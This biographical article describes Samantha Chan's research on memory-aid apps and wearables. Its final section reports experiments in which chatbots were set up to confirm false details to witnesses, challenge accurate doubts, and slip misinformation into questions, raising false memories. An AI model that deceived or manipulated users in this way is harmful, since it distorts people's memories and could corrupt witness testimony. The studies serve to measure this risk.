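# Samantha W. T. Chan: career and research on technology and human memory

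## Engineering degree and doctorate in Auckland, to 2022

Samantha W. T. Chan is a researcher in human-computer interaction and an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. She builds apps and wearable devices that help people remember, and she has co-authored experiments in which AI systems led people to misremember.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computing devices. An HCI researcher might ask why older people give up on a reminder app, then redesign it and see whether they keep using it. Chan specialises in memory augmentation, which means using technology to train a person's memory, as a flash-card program does, or to store and retrieve information for them, as a phone calendar does. Her doctoral work dealt mostly with prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intended action later, such as taking a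 pill after dinner. Someone can know that the doctor prescribed the pill and still forget to take it when dinner ends. In *Augmenting Human Memory*, a report on a research seminar, Billinghurst, Davies and colleagues name prospective memory among the kinds that decline most in old age, and say that recognition holds up better.

NTU's *Faculty at CCDS* page lists Chan's degrees as a Bachelor of Engineering in electrical engineering from the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) in 2016 and a PhD in bioengineering from the University of Auckland in 2022. MIT Media Lab's *Samantha Chan* profile also includes product development in the first degree. It lists undated posts as a visiting researcher at the NUS-HCI Lab in Singapore and a junior researcher at Mercari R4D, the research arm of the Japanese online marketplace Mercari.

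Chan's doctorate on phone apps and forgetfulness was in bioengineering mostly because of where her lab was based. She worked in the Augmented Human Lab, which the engineer Suranga Nanayakkara founded in 2011 to design interfaces that extend what people can perceive and think, according to National University of Singapore's *Suranga Nanayakkara* page. The lab began at SUTD, and Nanayakkara moved his team of 15 to Auckland in March 2018, as Smithsonian magazine's *Inside Professor Nanayakkara's Futuristic Augmented Human Lab* recounts. There it became part of the Auckland Bioengineering Institute, so its doctoral students took bioengineering degrees. When Chan (2018) appealed for volunteers in *Test an app designed to improve your memory*, she introduced herself as a first-year PhD student in "Bioengineering (Human-Computer Interactions)". The label also suits the work, since a good part of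 it involved reading signals from the body.

### Memory training on a phone

The app in that appeal, ProspecFit, let older adults practise a memory exercise at home. Psychologists had mostly taught the exercise in person, in laboratories. It is called the implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed in the 1990s. Chan's papers call it the "when-then" technique. The person first puts the plan into a sentence that ties the action to an event, a time or a place, and then pictures carrying it out. The cue is meant to bring the action to mind more or less automatically. Ageing seems to affect automatic processes of this sort less than it affects deliberate effort, so the technique looked promising for older people.

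Before the trial, Chan, Buddhika and colleagues (2019, *ProspecFit*) held a focus group with eight older adults, who blamed many of their lapses on distraction. The participants already used lists, calendars and reminders, but complained that reminders were annoying and a hassle to set up. Their habits also shaped the app's 48 practice tasks, which covered activities such as banking, email, bookings and shopping.

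One task was to transfer money to a bank account in 23 minutes' time. The app displayed a sentence with blanks for a place, a time and an action. Someone reading the task in the kitchen at two o'clock might complete it as "When I am at the kitchen table at 2:23, then I will transfer money to my bank account." The next screen repeated the sentence and gave the user a 30-second timer for imagining the scene, such as the table, the clock and the phone in hand. At 2:23 the user had to remember the plan without a reminder, open a page of simulated services, choose the bank account and submit a form. Other tasks depended on an event instead of a time. For these, a phone notification such as "You have just returned home" represented the event but did not mention what the user had planned to do.

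Chan had hoped to recruit 20 to 30 people for the main study, but only ten took part, aged 61 to 80. The researchers randomly assigned five to the training and five to a control group. On each of 12 days, participants picked an hour, read four task instructions once each, and tried to carry them out 20 to 45 minutes later without notes or alarms. For the first six days, the training group wrote and pictured a plan for every task. The researchers then switched those steps off remotely, without warning, to see whether people would keep using the technique unprompted. The control group did the same tasks without the planning steps.

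Everyone also took two tests before and after the 12 days. In one, the Cambridge Test of Prospective Memory, participants had to remember to do six things within 25 minutes. The other was a questionnaire about everyday memory lapses, on which a higher score meant that participants rated their own memory as better.

| Measure (group medians) | Training group | Control group | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
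| Minutes away from the right time, all tasks | 2.6 | 5.7 | p = 0.028 |
| The same, time-based tasks | 1.6 | 3.2 | p = 0.047 |
| The same, event-based tasks | 3.0 | 5.4 | p = 0.047 |
| Tasks done correctly, out of 48 | 38 | 34 | p = 0.09 |
| Cambridge test, out of 36, before and after | 21, then 28 | 25, then 27 | p = 0.22 and 0.89 |
| Self-rated prospective memory, before and after | 44, then 46 | 50, then 48 | p = 0.041 and 0.50 |

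The p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the training did nothing, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. By that standard, the trained participants were more punctual and felt that their memory had improved, but their gain on the Cambridge test could be due to chance. The punctuality measure leaves out tasks that participants forgot altogether, because those have no response time. Forgotten tasks do lower the share of tasks completed correctly, which was higher in the training group (80.3% against 66.5%), but with so few participants this difference could also be due to chance.

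Even the positive results are uncertain. Chan and colleagues ran 15 such tests on these and related measures, and four gave p-values below 0.05, all between 0.028 and 0.047. None of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The control group also spent less time on each task, because its members did not have to write a sentence or spend half a minute on visualization, so some of the benefit could have come from extra rehearsal. However, the training group started with lower scores on both the Cambridge test and the questionnaire, which makes it less likely that its members simply had better memories to begin with.

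The researchers had expected the training group to get more tasks right over the practice days, but it did not. They suggest that people learned the method and benefited from it immediately, which would fit earlier research in which using the technique once had effects for three weeks. That is possible, but the daily figures are uneven. The control group nearly caught up in punctuality on days 7 to 9, just after the training stopped, and then fell behind again.

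The participants' diaries and interviews are in some ways more informative. Four of the five trained people kept using the technique after the app stopped prompting them, and three adapted it to their existing habits, for instance by combining it with silent repetition or working the tasks into a story. Two found it hard to picture anything and relied on the sentence. The fifth person, asked in a quiz to make a plan for taking medication, gave an ordinary reminder to take it after dinner, with no place and no when-then form. The app could not detect such mistakes, and the researchers proposed that a later version check the sentences and suggest corrections.

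They also acknowledged that 12 days was too short to show long-term effects, that ten people could not represent older adults in general, and that the tasks were hypothetical. Two participants said the tasks made little sense to them because the tasks were not their own. The final tests took place within five days of the end of the study, so they do not show whether anyone was still using the technique a month later.

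### A coach that waits for a calm moment

ProspecFit relied on users remembering to practise, which was a problem for people who forget their intentions. Chan's other project of this period, Prospero, was meant to avoid this. *Prospero* (Chan, Zhang and Nanayakkara, 2019) describes a memory coach that teaches the same when-then technique in conversation and suggests a session when the wearer seems relaxed. The user wears a sensor wristband and a bone-conduction headset, and keeps an Android phone nearby. Users who prefer not to talk can type instead.

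The wristband measures skin conductance and heart-rate variability. Skin conductance is how easily a tiny electric current passes across the skin, and it rises with sweating when a person is aroused, attentive or working hard mentally. Heart-rate variability is how much the gaps between heartbeats vary, and it tends to fall under sustained concentration. Prospero summarises it as RMSSD, the square root of the average squared difference between successive gaps. For example, gaps of 800, 880 and 800 milliseconds differ by 80 each time, so their RMSSD is 80 milliseconds.

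The phone records a baseline when the wristband first connects, then calculates RMSSD and skin conductance over five-minute periods. If RMSSD is above 80 milliseconds and skin conductance is close to its resting level, below 0.5 microsiemens, the coach says the user seems more relaxed and offers a practice session, now or later. It then asks for a real task and the time, event and place that go with it. In the sample conversation, the user wants to buy a film ticket, decides to do it at the desk at home, puts this into a when-then sentence and pictures the scene. Because the task is the user's own, Prospero avoids ProspecFit's problem with invented errands.

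Chan and colleagues took the thresholds from preliminary recordings, one of which covers five hours of a day with breakfast, work, a walk and a nap. This is a crude way to detect calm, because heart-rate variability differs between people and usually declines with age. A single cut-off is unlikely to suit everyone, and is least likely to suit the older users the coach was for. The researchers described the method as an approximation and hoped to replace it with machine learning. They also wanted to add a do-not-disturb setting and replace the three devices with a single headset.

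The published test of Prospero involved two people, aged 55 and 57. They sat still for five minutes, explored the system, and then spent five minutes on the Stroop test, a mildly stressful exercise in which the names of colours appear in ink of a different colour. While they rested afterwards, the coach offered practice. Both liked the idea, though one pointed out that being calm did not always mean she wanted to practise, and was glad she could postpone it. The trigger worked in this staged sequence of stress and rest, but nobody measured whether the coach improved anyone's memory. The lab later tested the prompting idea with 21 older adults, who were more receptive to prompts and to training under low mental load than under high. This supports the timing rule but provides little evidence about memory itself.

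Prospero won a gold award in the student digital category of New Zealand's Best Design Awards and an honourable mention in *Fast Company*'s World Changing Ideas Awards, according to the National University of Singapore page on Nanayakkara.

### Training memory or replacing it

Chan's doctoral thesis, *Augmenting Human Prospective Memory Through Cognition-Aware Technologies*, placed these projects within a wider argument that many existing devices cannot account for the complicated situations in which people forget things. A calendar alarm, for example, goes off at the set time even if its owner is driving. "Cognition-aware" technology would estimate the user's state of mind, largely from signals such as skin conductance, and adapt its help accordingly.

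In her thesis, Chan distinguished enhancing memory by training the person, as ProspecFit does, from assisting it by having a device do part of the work. For assistance, she discussed systems that might use body signals to detect, for example, when someone has recognised what they are looking at. Both kinds of help fail if people ignore them, so she also studied what makes people receptive. One answer was to prompt them at calm moments, and another was to deliver reminders in the voices of friends and family. She collected users' opinions of the second idea and discussed how it might make them more willing to respond.

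The psychologists Charness, Best and Souders had made a similar distinction in *Memory function and supportive technology* (2012), between changing the user, by teaching memory techniques, and changing the tool or the surroundings. The case for changing the user is based partly on a worry about dependence. Pattie Maes, who leads the MIT group that Chan later joined, told Smithsonian magazine that there is "always a cost" to such aids, because people sometimes lose a little of the ability that a device augments. Her example was Google Maps, which has largely removed the need to know where one is. Chan and colleagues wrote, more mildly, that reminder systems are convenient but might not improve memory itself.

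Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2023), however, note in *Benefits from prospective memory offloading depend on memory load and reminder type* that earlier studies found reminders to improve prospective memory performance both in the laboratory and in everyday settings. An alarm is the obvious choice for someone who must take heart medication at eight every evening, and nothing in Chan's doctoral studies suggests that a when-then plan would work better. The ProspecFit trial could not have shown this, because both groups had to do without external aids during the task hour. The trial also did not test the larger hope in her early papers, that training might slow age-related decline. It is more plausible that training helps when nobody has set an alarm and that people can use it alongside ordinary aids. One ProspecFit participant planned to use the technique while writing her daily task list, and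 the researchers built on her idea by imagining a to-do app that would gradually shift from reminding people to training them.

### The 2022 award

NTU credits Chan with a 2022 Distinguished Paper Award from IMWUT, a journal on mobile and wearable computing that had also published ProspecFit. The winning paper, listed in UbiComp / ISWC's *Award Winners* (2023), is *Total VREcall*, from the journal's June 2022 issue. Chan is the second of its eight authors, after Kunal Gupta. The award is dated by the paper's publication but was presented at the UbiComp conference in 2023. Eight of the more than 200 papers in the 2022 volume received it, according to Diehl (2023), in *Samantha Chan and collaborators win Distinguished Paper Award at UbiComp 2023*.

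*Total VREcall* (Gupta, Chan and colleagues, 2022) deals with memories of one's own past, whereas Chan's thesis dealt with future intentions, but both rely on the same kinds of body signal. In virtual reality, 20 people recalled personal memories in response to positive, negative and neutral cue words while the researchers recorded their skin conductance, heart-rate variability, gaze and pupil size. Recall significantly affected peaks in skin conductance and how often people blinked. A general model recognised from the signals when someone was recalling a memory with 77.1% accuracy. Models fitted to individuals reached up to 95.1%, but a device using such a model would first need recordings from its wearer.

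## Wearable memory assistants at the MIT Media Lab

After Auckland, Chan became a postdoctoral fellow in Fluid Interfaces, Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab. The group designs wearable and immersive devices to support memory, attention and other mental abilities. Her Media Lab profile gives no start date. Her main collaborator on memory devices there was Wazeer Zulfikar. They worked on Memoro, which answers questions about past conversations, and MemPal, which helps older adults find things at home.

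Both devices use a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system that generates text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Owners of earlier wearable recorders had to search by keyword or browse on a screen, whereas an LLM can interpret a loosely worded question and reply in a few words. With the new devices, Chan's work also moved from training people to remember their intentions, as ProspecFit had done, to storing information for them.

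### Recovering a detail in mid-conversation

People often forget a name or a fact during a conversation, when it is a bad time to search a phone. In *Memoro*, Zulfikar, Chan and Maes (2024) tried to make the search short enough to fit into the conversation. Zulfikar was the first author, which in this field usually means leading the project, and Chan was the second.

Memoro uses a bone-conduction headset, which carries sound through the skull and leaves the ears open. Its microphone is always on, and Google's speech recognition transcribes everything it picks up, including what other people say. The software keeps the latest 75 characters, about a sentence, as the "current context" and stores older text in blocks, each with the time of recording.

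A small language model converts each block into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so that the software can search the blocks by meaning. Passages with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The software compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the passages have little in common. It can therefore match a question about someone's outdoor hobbies to a stored remark that he likes to hike and jog, even though the two share no keywords.

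Suppose someone at home asks the wearer to buy eggs, bread and six bananas. Later, in the supermarket, the wearer tells an attendant "I have bought eggs and bread" but cannot remember the rest. In Memoro's Query Mode, the wearer holds down a button and asks, "What was the third thing?" The question is too vague on its own, so the software adds the current context before searching for the ten most similar blocks. It puts these in chronological order and sends them, with the question and the context, to OpenAI's GPT-3, which writes an answer. A second request to GPT-3 removes anything the wearer has already said or does not need, and the wearer hears "Bananas".

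Queryless Mode lets the wearer search without asking a question. For example, the wearer says "I have bought eggs and bread but need to buy", then presses the button and pauses. The system uses GPT-3 to predict the question from the current context, and the search then runs as before. This adds about a second of processing but saves the wearer the roughly three seconds needed to ask.

The researchers tested both modes with 20 people aged 18 to 32. Participants listened to two-minute introductions to four fictional people, with far more detail about their jobs, families and hobbies than participants could easily remember. After each introduction, they did arithmetic as a distraction and then discussed the person with a researcher, who worked six set questions into the conversation. Each participant had one conversation without help, one with each mode of Memoro, and one with a baseline assistant.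 The baseline used the same LLM but needed fully worded questions and gave full-length answers.

| Measure (averages) | No system | Baseline | Query Mode | Queryless Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in recall, out of 100 | 43.1 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Difficulty of recall, out of 100 | 65.4 | 40.7 | 26.8 | 34.0 |
| Naturalness of conversation, out of 7 | 5.75 | 4.30 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| Length of answer, in characters | – | 115 | 17 | 21 |
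| Correct answers | – | 80.3% | 84.0% | 70.7% |
| Incorrect answers | – | 2.9% | 6.7% | 23.5% |
| Usability, out of 100 | – | 68.8 | 80.0 | 77.1 |

Most of the remaining answers were either correct admissions that the stored text did not contain the information or the result of misheard speech.

All three assistants made people much more confident, and the baseline did nearly as well as Memoro, so most of the gain seems to come from having a searchable record, however the assistant presents it. Memoro's design made more difference to how people felt about using it. In Query Mode, its answers were about 85% shorter than the baseline's, and 19 of the 20 participants ranked at least one of its modes above the baseline. Ten liked Queryless Mode best. Four preferred having no assistant, including the only two who had described their listening memory as extremely good.

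Participants' confidence does not show that their recall was accurate, because the researchers did not score how much they actually recalled. The conclusion that Memoro preserved conversation quality is also a little generous. Participants' ratings of their own attention, concentration, eye contact and relaxation did not differ significantly between conditions, but the p-values for concentration and eye contact were 0.066 and 0.072, and a study of 20 people can easily miss a modest effect. Conversations also felt significantly less natural with every assistant.

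Participants preferred Queryless Mode, but it was also wrong most often, usually because it inferred the wrong question. One participant had said that a man's favourite authors were Neil Gaiman and Ursula, and wanted Ursula's surname. The system instead looked up the man's hobbies and interests. Zulfikar and colleagues report that participants could spot the errors and ask again. A list of hobbies is easy to recognise as the wrong answer, but a plausible wrong surname would be harder to catch, because someone who has forgotten the right one has little to check it against.

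The researchers acknowledge that an LLM can also invent answers that are not in the stored text, and suggest that a more structured database might help. They are also concerned that an assistant might change what the wearer remembers by retrieving some memories and not others, because recalling some memories strengthens them and can weaken others. Chan later took part in experiments on whether AI can create false memories.

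Memoro also records people who have not chosen to wear it. Zulfikar and colleagues assumed in their study that everyone had consented, but they note that secret recording is illegal in some places and that their design does not yet address bystanders' privacy. They suggest storing notes instead of transcripts, letting people opt in or out, and erasing recordings on request. One participant preferred Query Mode because the other person could tell that the wearer was consulting something, while another thought it rude to talk to a device during a conversation. Queryless Mode avoids that rudeness, but it does so by making the consultation harder for the other person to notice.

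In a longer trial outside the laboratory, ten people aged 60 to 86 wore a later version, Memoro V2, for ten days, according to MIT Media Lab's *Memoro* page. They recorded more than 140 hours of speech and used its memory functions over 460 times, or nearly five times a day each. V2 also reminded them of commitments they had mentioned and summarised their conversations at the end of the day. The researchers found that wearers came to see continuous recording less as an intrusion and more as part of the benefit. Their friends and relatives, who did not get that benefit, may have felt differently. The page does not name V2's developers, so it is unclear whether Chan worked on it.

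### Finding lost objects at home

Memoro's first participants were young adults in a laboratory. The next device, MemPal, was for older people, and researchers tested it in older people's homes. Maniar, Chan and colleagues (2025) began by talking to older adults, caregivers and physicians and reading online forums. Lost objects came up repeatedly. One caregiver described a mother-in-law who would ransack her room all night for a purse she thought someone had stolen, when it was in the closet. Natasha Maniar was the first of the paper's six authors, Chan the second and Zulfikar the third.

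MemPal's prototype consists of an iPhone on a neck mount, with its camera tilted towards the wearer's hands, and a bone-conduction headset. The wearer first walks around the home for one to five minutes, naming each room aloud, so that the software can later recognise the rooms from camera images. After that, the software analyses activity only when it detects the wearer's hands. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images as well as text, describes what the person is doing and holding and what is in the background. The software saves these descriptions in a time-stamped text diary and is designed not to store the images.

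One participant, for example, put a ring on a wooden jewellery box. The diary entry listed the object as a ring, the room as the bedroom, and the background as a figurine, a mirror and a wall. When the participant later asked "Pal" where the ring was, the software found the latest entry for a ring and replied with the room and the background. If the name in the question does not exactly match one in the diary, the software retrieves the ten most similar entries, much as Memoro does, and an LLM uses them to answer. The user can then ask for more detail. If the software cannot find the object, it replies "I'm not sure."

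Fifteen people aged 62 to 96 tried MemPal. Eight had normal cognitive ability, four had noticed a decline in their own memory or thinking, and three had mild cognitive impairment. Each participant wore the camera while placing 20 objects, such as keys, glasses and medication, around the home, half of them out of sight. About 40 minutes later, a researcher named the objects one at a time and gave the participant up to three minutes to find each. Participants looked for six or seven objects without help, six or seven with MemPal's spoken answers, and the rest with a laptop showing a picture of the object's last known place.

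With MemPal, participants found 97% of the objects, compared with 81% without help, and searched an average of 1.1 rooms per object instead of 1.9. They also rated the locations as easier to recall. Pictures worked about as well as speech. But the search figures exclude every case in which MemPal gave a wrong answer, and 28% of its spoken answers were wrong.

Maniar and colleagues excluded MemPal's errors to measure how much a correct answer helps. When they included the errors, the difference in objects found was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.054), although people still searched fewer rooms (p = 0.007). The second analysis is a better guide to how useful the prototype was, because anyone using MemPal at home would get wrong answers as well as right ones.

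Accuracy ranged between homes from 29% for one participant to 100% for three others. The software often misidentified the object or the room, and it missed some objects altogether. Participants had to be careful to put things down in view of the camera, and one said that people would need instruction in how to do it. This is a serious limitation for a device meant to help people who put things down without thinking. The test was also somewhat artificial, because participants had hidden the objects deliberately and sometimes remembered where they were. The researchers would have preferred a gap of several days but thought it would introduce other problems.

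MemPal's average usability score was 69.4 out of 100, slightly above the usual benchmark of 68. Three participants declined to fill in the questionnaire because they thought the system was too early in its development. Two of them had received the least accurate answers in the study, so the average is probably too high.

Most participants were comfortable sharing their activity diary with caregivers and doctors, though a few said it would depend on the circumstances. One did not want constant monitoring for herself but could see the need for it if her husband lived alone. Storing text instead of pictures offers some privacy protection, but the prototype still sent its images to an outside company's model for analysis. The researchers hope to replace that model with smaller ones that run on the device.

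A two-and-a-half-hour session was too short to show whether people would come to rely on MemPal too much. Maniar and colleagues call for a long-term study of how such dependence might affect memory. They also report that physicians and speech therapists suggested having the assistant quiz users so that they practise remembering. Zulfikar and colleagues had similarly proposed that Memoro could give clues instead of complete answers. Either change would bring back some of the memory training in Chan's earlier work, but neither study tested such a change.

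*REMORA* (2026), a paper on another voice-based memory assistant, makes the more practical objection that Memoro and MemPal each need a dedicated wearable, which limits them to people who can obtain one and tolerate wearing it. Wearing the device may be a bigger obstacle than obtaining the parts. Both prototypes used commercial headsets, and MemPal's camera was an ordinary phone, but five of MemPal's 15 participants complained about the camera's bulk or weight.

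Memoro received an honourable mention in the student category of *Fast Company*'s 2024 World Changing Ideas awards. Prototypes for Humanity lists Chan on the team for *MemPal*, which was exhibited in Dubai.

### Rhythm and attention

Chan also worked on attention, since people are less likely to remember what they did not notice. She and Nathan Whitmore were equal first authors of *Improving Attention Using Wearables via Haptic and Multimodal Rhythmic Stimuli* (2024), which tested whether rhythmic light, sound or vibration from a wearable could help people concentrate. The 20 participants wore a vibrating wristband and glasses with red lights and a speaker. They watched a series of digits and pressed the spacebar for every digit except 3. Without stimulation, they wrongly pressed it for 52% of the 3s. This fell to 42% with sound and light together, 44% with vibration and 46% with sound alone,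 while light alone had no significant effect.

One theory was that brainwaves would synchronize with the rhythm, in which case 40 pulses a second should have worked better than 10. It did not, and the researchers think the stimulation probably just made people more alert. The effects were small to moderate, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Participants could also tell when the devices were on, so some of the improvement might be a placebo effect.

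The second part of the study dealt with this problem more directly. Twelve other people wore a Fitbit smartwatch for five days and tried two vibration patterns and a sham mode, which did nothing but was described by the researchers as imperceptible ultrasound. Participants found the watch easy to use and turned on the vibration for an average of 33 minutes a day. Five of the 12 reported better attention with a varying rhythm, three with a constant one and one with the sham. With so few people, neither these differences nor those in how effective participants rated each mode were statistically significant. Participants did find the sham significantly more comfortable.

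## Experiments on false memories caused by AI, 2024 to 2026

While building memory aids at MIT, Chan worked on three experiments that tested whether AI can give people false memories, which are recollections of things that did not happen or happened differently. Her collaborators included Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine.

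Loftus is known for her research on the misinformation effect, in which misleading information encountered after an event changes a person's memory of it. In 1974, she and J. C. Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked them how fast the cars had been going. The estimates varied with the verb in the question, such as "smashed" or "contacted". In a later experiment, a quarter of participants came to report that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, which had not happened. In a larger replication in 2023, 35% did.

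### A chatbot that questions witnesses

In the first experiment, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues adapted Loftus's methods to a police interview (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). Chan, Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri were equal first authors, with Chan listed first.

The researchers recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. Participants then played Pac-Man for a few minutes as a distraction, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 of them to each of four conditions. The control group was not questioned at this stage. The second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. The third group got the same questions from an "AI police chatbot" that followed a fixed script, and the fourth got them from a chatbot that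 used GPT-4 to comment on each answer.

One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Someone thinking about the camera could easily accept the false detail about the car without noticing. When a participant answered yes, the GPT-4 chatbot replied that this was correct, repeated the detail, and added that the camera had probably recorded the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. It then praised the participant's attention to detail.

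After another short distraction, all four groups answered 25 follow-up questions, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). An answer above 4 on any of the five critical questions counted as a false memory. All but six participants answered the same questions again a week later.

| Group averages | Control | Survey | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
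|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memories out of five, same day | 0.54 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.82 |
| False memories out of five, a week later | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| Confidence score (0 to 3), same day | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Confidence score (0 to 3), a week later | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.12 |

On the day of the experiment, the GPT-4 group had about 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group (1.82 versus 0.54) and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. Its differences from the survey group (p = 0.012) and the scripted chatbot group (p = 0.040) were statistically significant. On average, participants in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. The paper correctly describes this figure as a share of responses in one place, but elsewhere mistakenly calls it a share of users. The share of users with at least one false memory could be quite different.

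A week later, the ratio of the GPT-4 group's false memories to the control group's had fallen to about 1.8 (1.84 / 1.02), because the control group's had nearly doubled while the GPT-4 group's had barely changed. The GPT-4 group still differed significantly from the control group, but no longer from the survey or scripted-chatbot groups. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants in the control and survey groups increasingly confused the video with later suggestions or with their own imagination. The follow-up questions may also have contributed, since even the control group had already read questions about a car and a tattoo.

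Because the GPT-4 group's average stayed stable, the researchers suggested that false memories from chatbots may last longer. The stable average shows that the effect had not worn off within a week, but an average can stay the same while individuals lose some false memories and form others.

The LLM's contribution to the effect is harder to determine. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey (p = 0.59), so being questioned by a supposed police AI made little detectable difference. The GPT-4 chatbot added feedback, and the researchers had instructed it to treat the false answers to the five misleading questions as "in line with the evidence". It could also challenge participants. When one doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant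 later reported seeing one.

The experiment did not include a scripted chatbot or human interviewer giving similar feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of an LLM from the effect of confirmation. Earlier research, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that confirming feedback from interviewers increases false memories. Loftus made the same point to a reporter in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*: "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." A fixed message reading "Your answer is correct" might have produced much of the effect. An LLM can fit its reply to the witness's answer, which could make it more persuasive, but that would need a separate test.

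Chan and colleagues also connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users whether or not they are right. This is a reasonable concern about a chatbot that interviews witnesses. However, their chatbot agreed because its instructions required it to, so the study does not show how often an ordinary LLM would confirm a witness's mistake.

The confidence results add less information than they seem to. The researchers calculated the score by subtracting 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, so "definitely yes" scored 3 and the weakest yes scored 1. Each false memory therefore scored at least 1, yet the control group averaged 0.48. The average appears to include zeros for people who had no false memories, in which case it partly repeats the count in the first row of the table. In the same-day test, confidence did not differ significantly between the three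 groups that had answered misleading questions.

The researchers had predicted that age, gender and education would affect how susceptible people were to false memories, but none of the three had a significant effect. The researchers still counted the prediction as supported because other traits were significant. People were more susceptible if they knew less about chatbots, knew more about AI in general, or were more interested in crime investigations. The model had 17 coefficients, and the first two findings are an odd combination, since people who know about AI usually know about chatbots. The result would need to be repeated before anyone used it to decide which witnesses are at risk.

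### Edited photos and videos

The second experiment examined a more everyday source of error, edited photos. Phone apps can now remove a stranger from a holiday photo or give everyone a smile, and people may later use the edited version to remember the day. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested in *Synthetic Human Memories* whether such edits change what people remember of the original. Chan was third of five authors, and the paper appeared at CHI, a major HCI conference, in April 2025.

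The 200 participants, all US residents, had two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including pictures of weddings and political meetings and a portrait of an astronaut. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set. Depending on their group, this contained the same photos, versions edited with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or five-second AI videos made from the edited versions. The researchers had edited only 12 of the 24 photos, for example by changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice.

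Participants then saw a copy of each original photo with part of it hidden and answered a question about that part, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

| Wrong answers about the 12 photos chosen for editing | Originals again | Videos of originals | Edited photos | Videos of edited photos |
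|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number out of 12 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Share of answers | 18.9% | 23.7% | 31.4% | 38.7% |
| Edits to people | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Edits to objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Edits to surroundings | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| Confidence in false memories, out of 7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of the edited photos made 2.05 times as many of these errors as the control group, and those who saw the edited photos made 1.67 times as many. Both differences were highly significant. The groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited photos, which makes it unlikely that one group had worse memories.

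The evidence that video worsens the effect is more mixed. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of false memories between the edited photos and the videos made from them. But the video group got fewer answers right, 5.3 out of 12 against 6.5 (p = 0.008), and was more confident in its false memories (p = 0.024).

Edits to people produced the most errors overall. The researchers conclude that edits to the surroundings had the largest relative effect, at 2.2 times the control rate, but their averages (33.3% versus a control rate of 9.5%) give a ratio of about 3.5. The ranking is weak evidence in either case, because the percentages appear to be based on only three photos for each type of edit. The low control rate for surroundings would then come from about 14 wrong answers in total.

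A wrong answer also does not prove that an edited photo replaced a memory. Participants had two minutes to view 24 photos, or five seconds each, and some probably never noticed whether the bride was smiling. They may have filled the gap with what they had just seen in the second set. A witness might still describe the edited scene in that case, but this is a weaker effect than changing a correct memory.

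The researchers told participants that the second set of images had been through a filter, and labelled the images as AI-enhanced. The label did not prevent the errors, and it is unknown whether it reduced them, because every group saw it. People might also be more likely to take "enhanced" to mean better colours than an added army vehicle, so a label that named the change could work better.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues are especially concerned about confidence, and cite the case of Steve Titus, which Loftus has often discussed. A rape victim picked Titus from a set of photographs without much certainty, but was far more certain by the trial, after suggestive identification procedures and further information from the police. Titus was convicted in 1980 and later exonerated when new evidence pointed to another man. He died at 35, shortly before his lawsuit against the police was due to be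 heard. In the photo experiment, confidence rose less, from 4.5 to 5.4 out of 7.

### False details in an ordinary chat

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), with Chan again as third author, included an honest chatbot for comparison, which the robbery study had lacked. The 180 participants each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short distraction, one group did nothing further, two read an AI summary of the article, and two discussed it with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got one that mixed false points with true ones.

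Participants then said whether each of 15 points had been in the article. Ten had, and five were misinformation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the group with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest real points. The misleading summary also produced slightly more false memories than the honest conditions or no intervention, but that difference could be due to chance.

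An anonymous blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the false-memory rate with the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times the control group's. The post is sensational in tone, so the figure needs some caution. In the post's example of the method, the chatbot mentioned rumours that security grants for small shops were a cover for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. This resembles the question about the robbers' car, because answering it means going along with the false part. Loftus described slipping falsehoods into a seemingly unrelated question as one of the most powerful techniques for manipulating memory, whether a person or an AI does it.

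People who talked to the misleading chatbot did worse than those who talked to the honest one, so the false content must have contributed to the result. The comparison with the summary suggests that false content is more effective in conversation. But a chat can also take longer than reading a summary and repeat the same point, and nobody tested a human partner who told the same falsehoods. With 36 people per group, the study could also have been too small to detect a real effect of the misleading summary.

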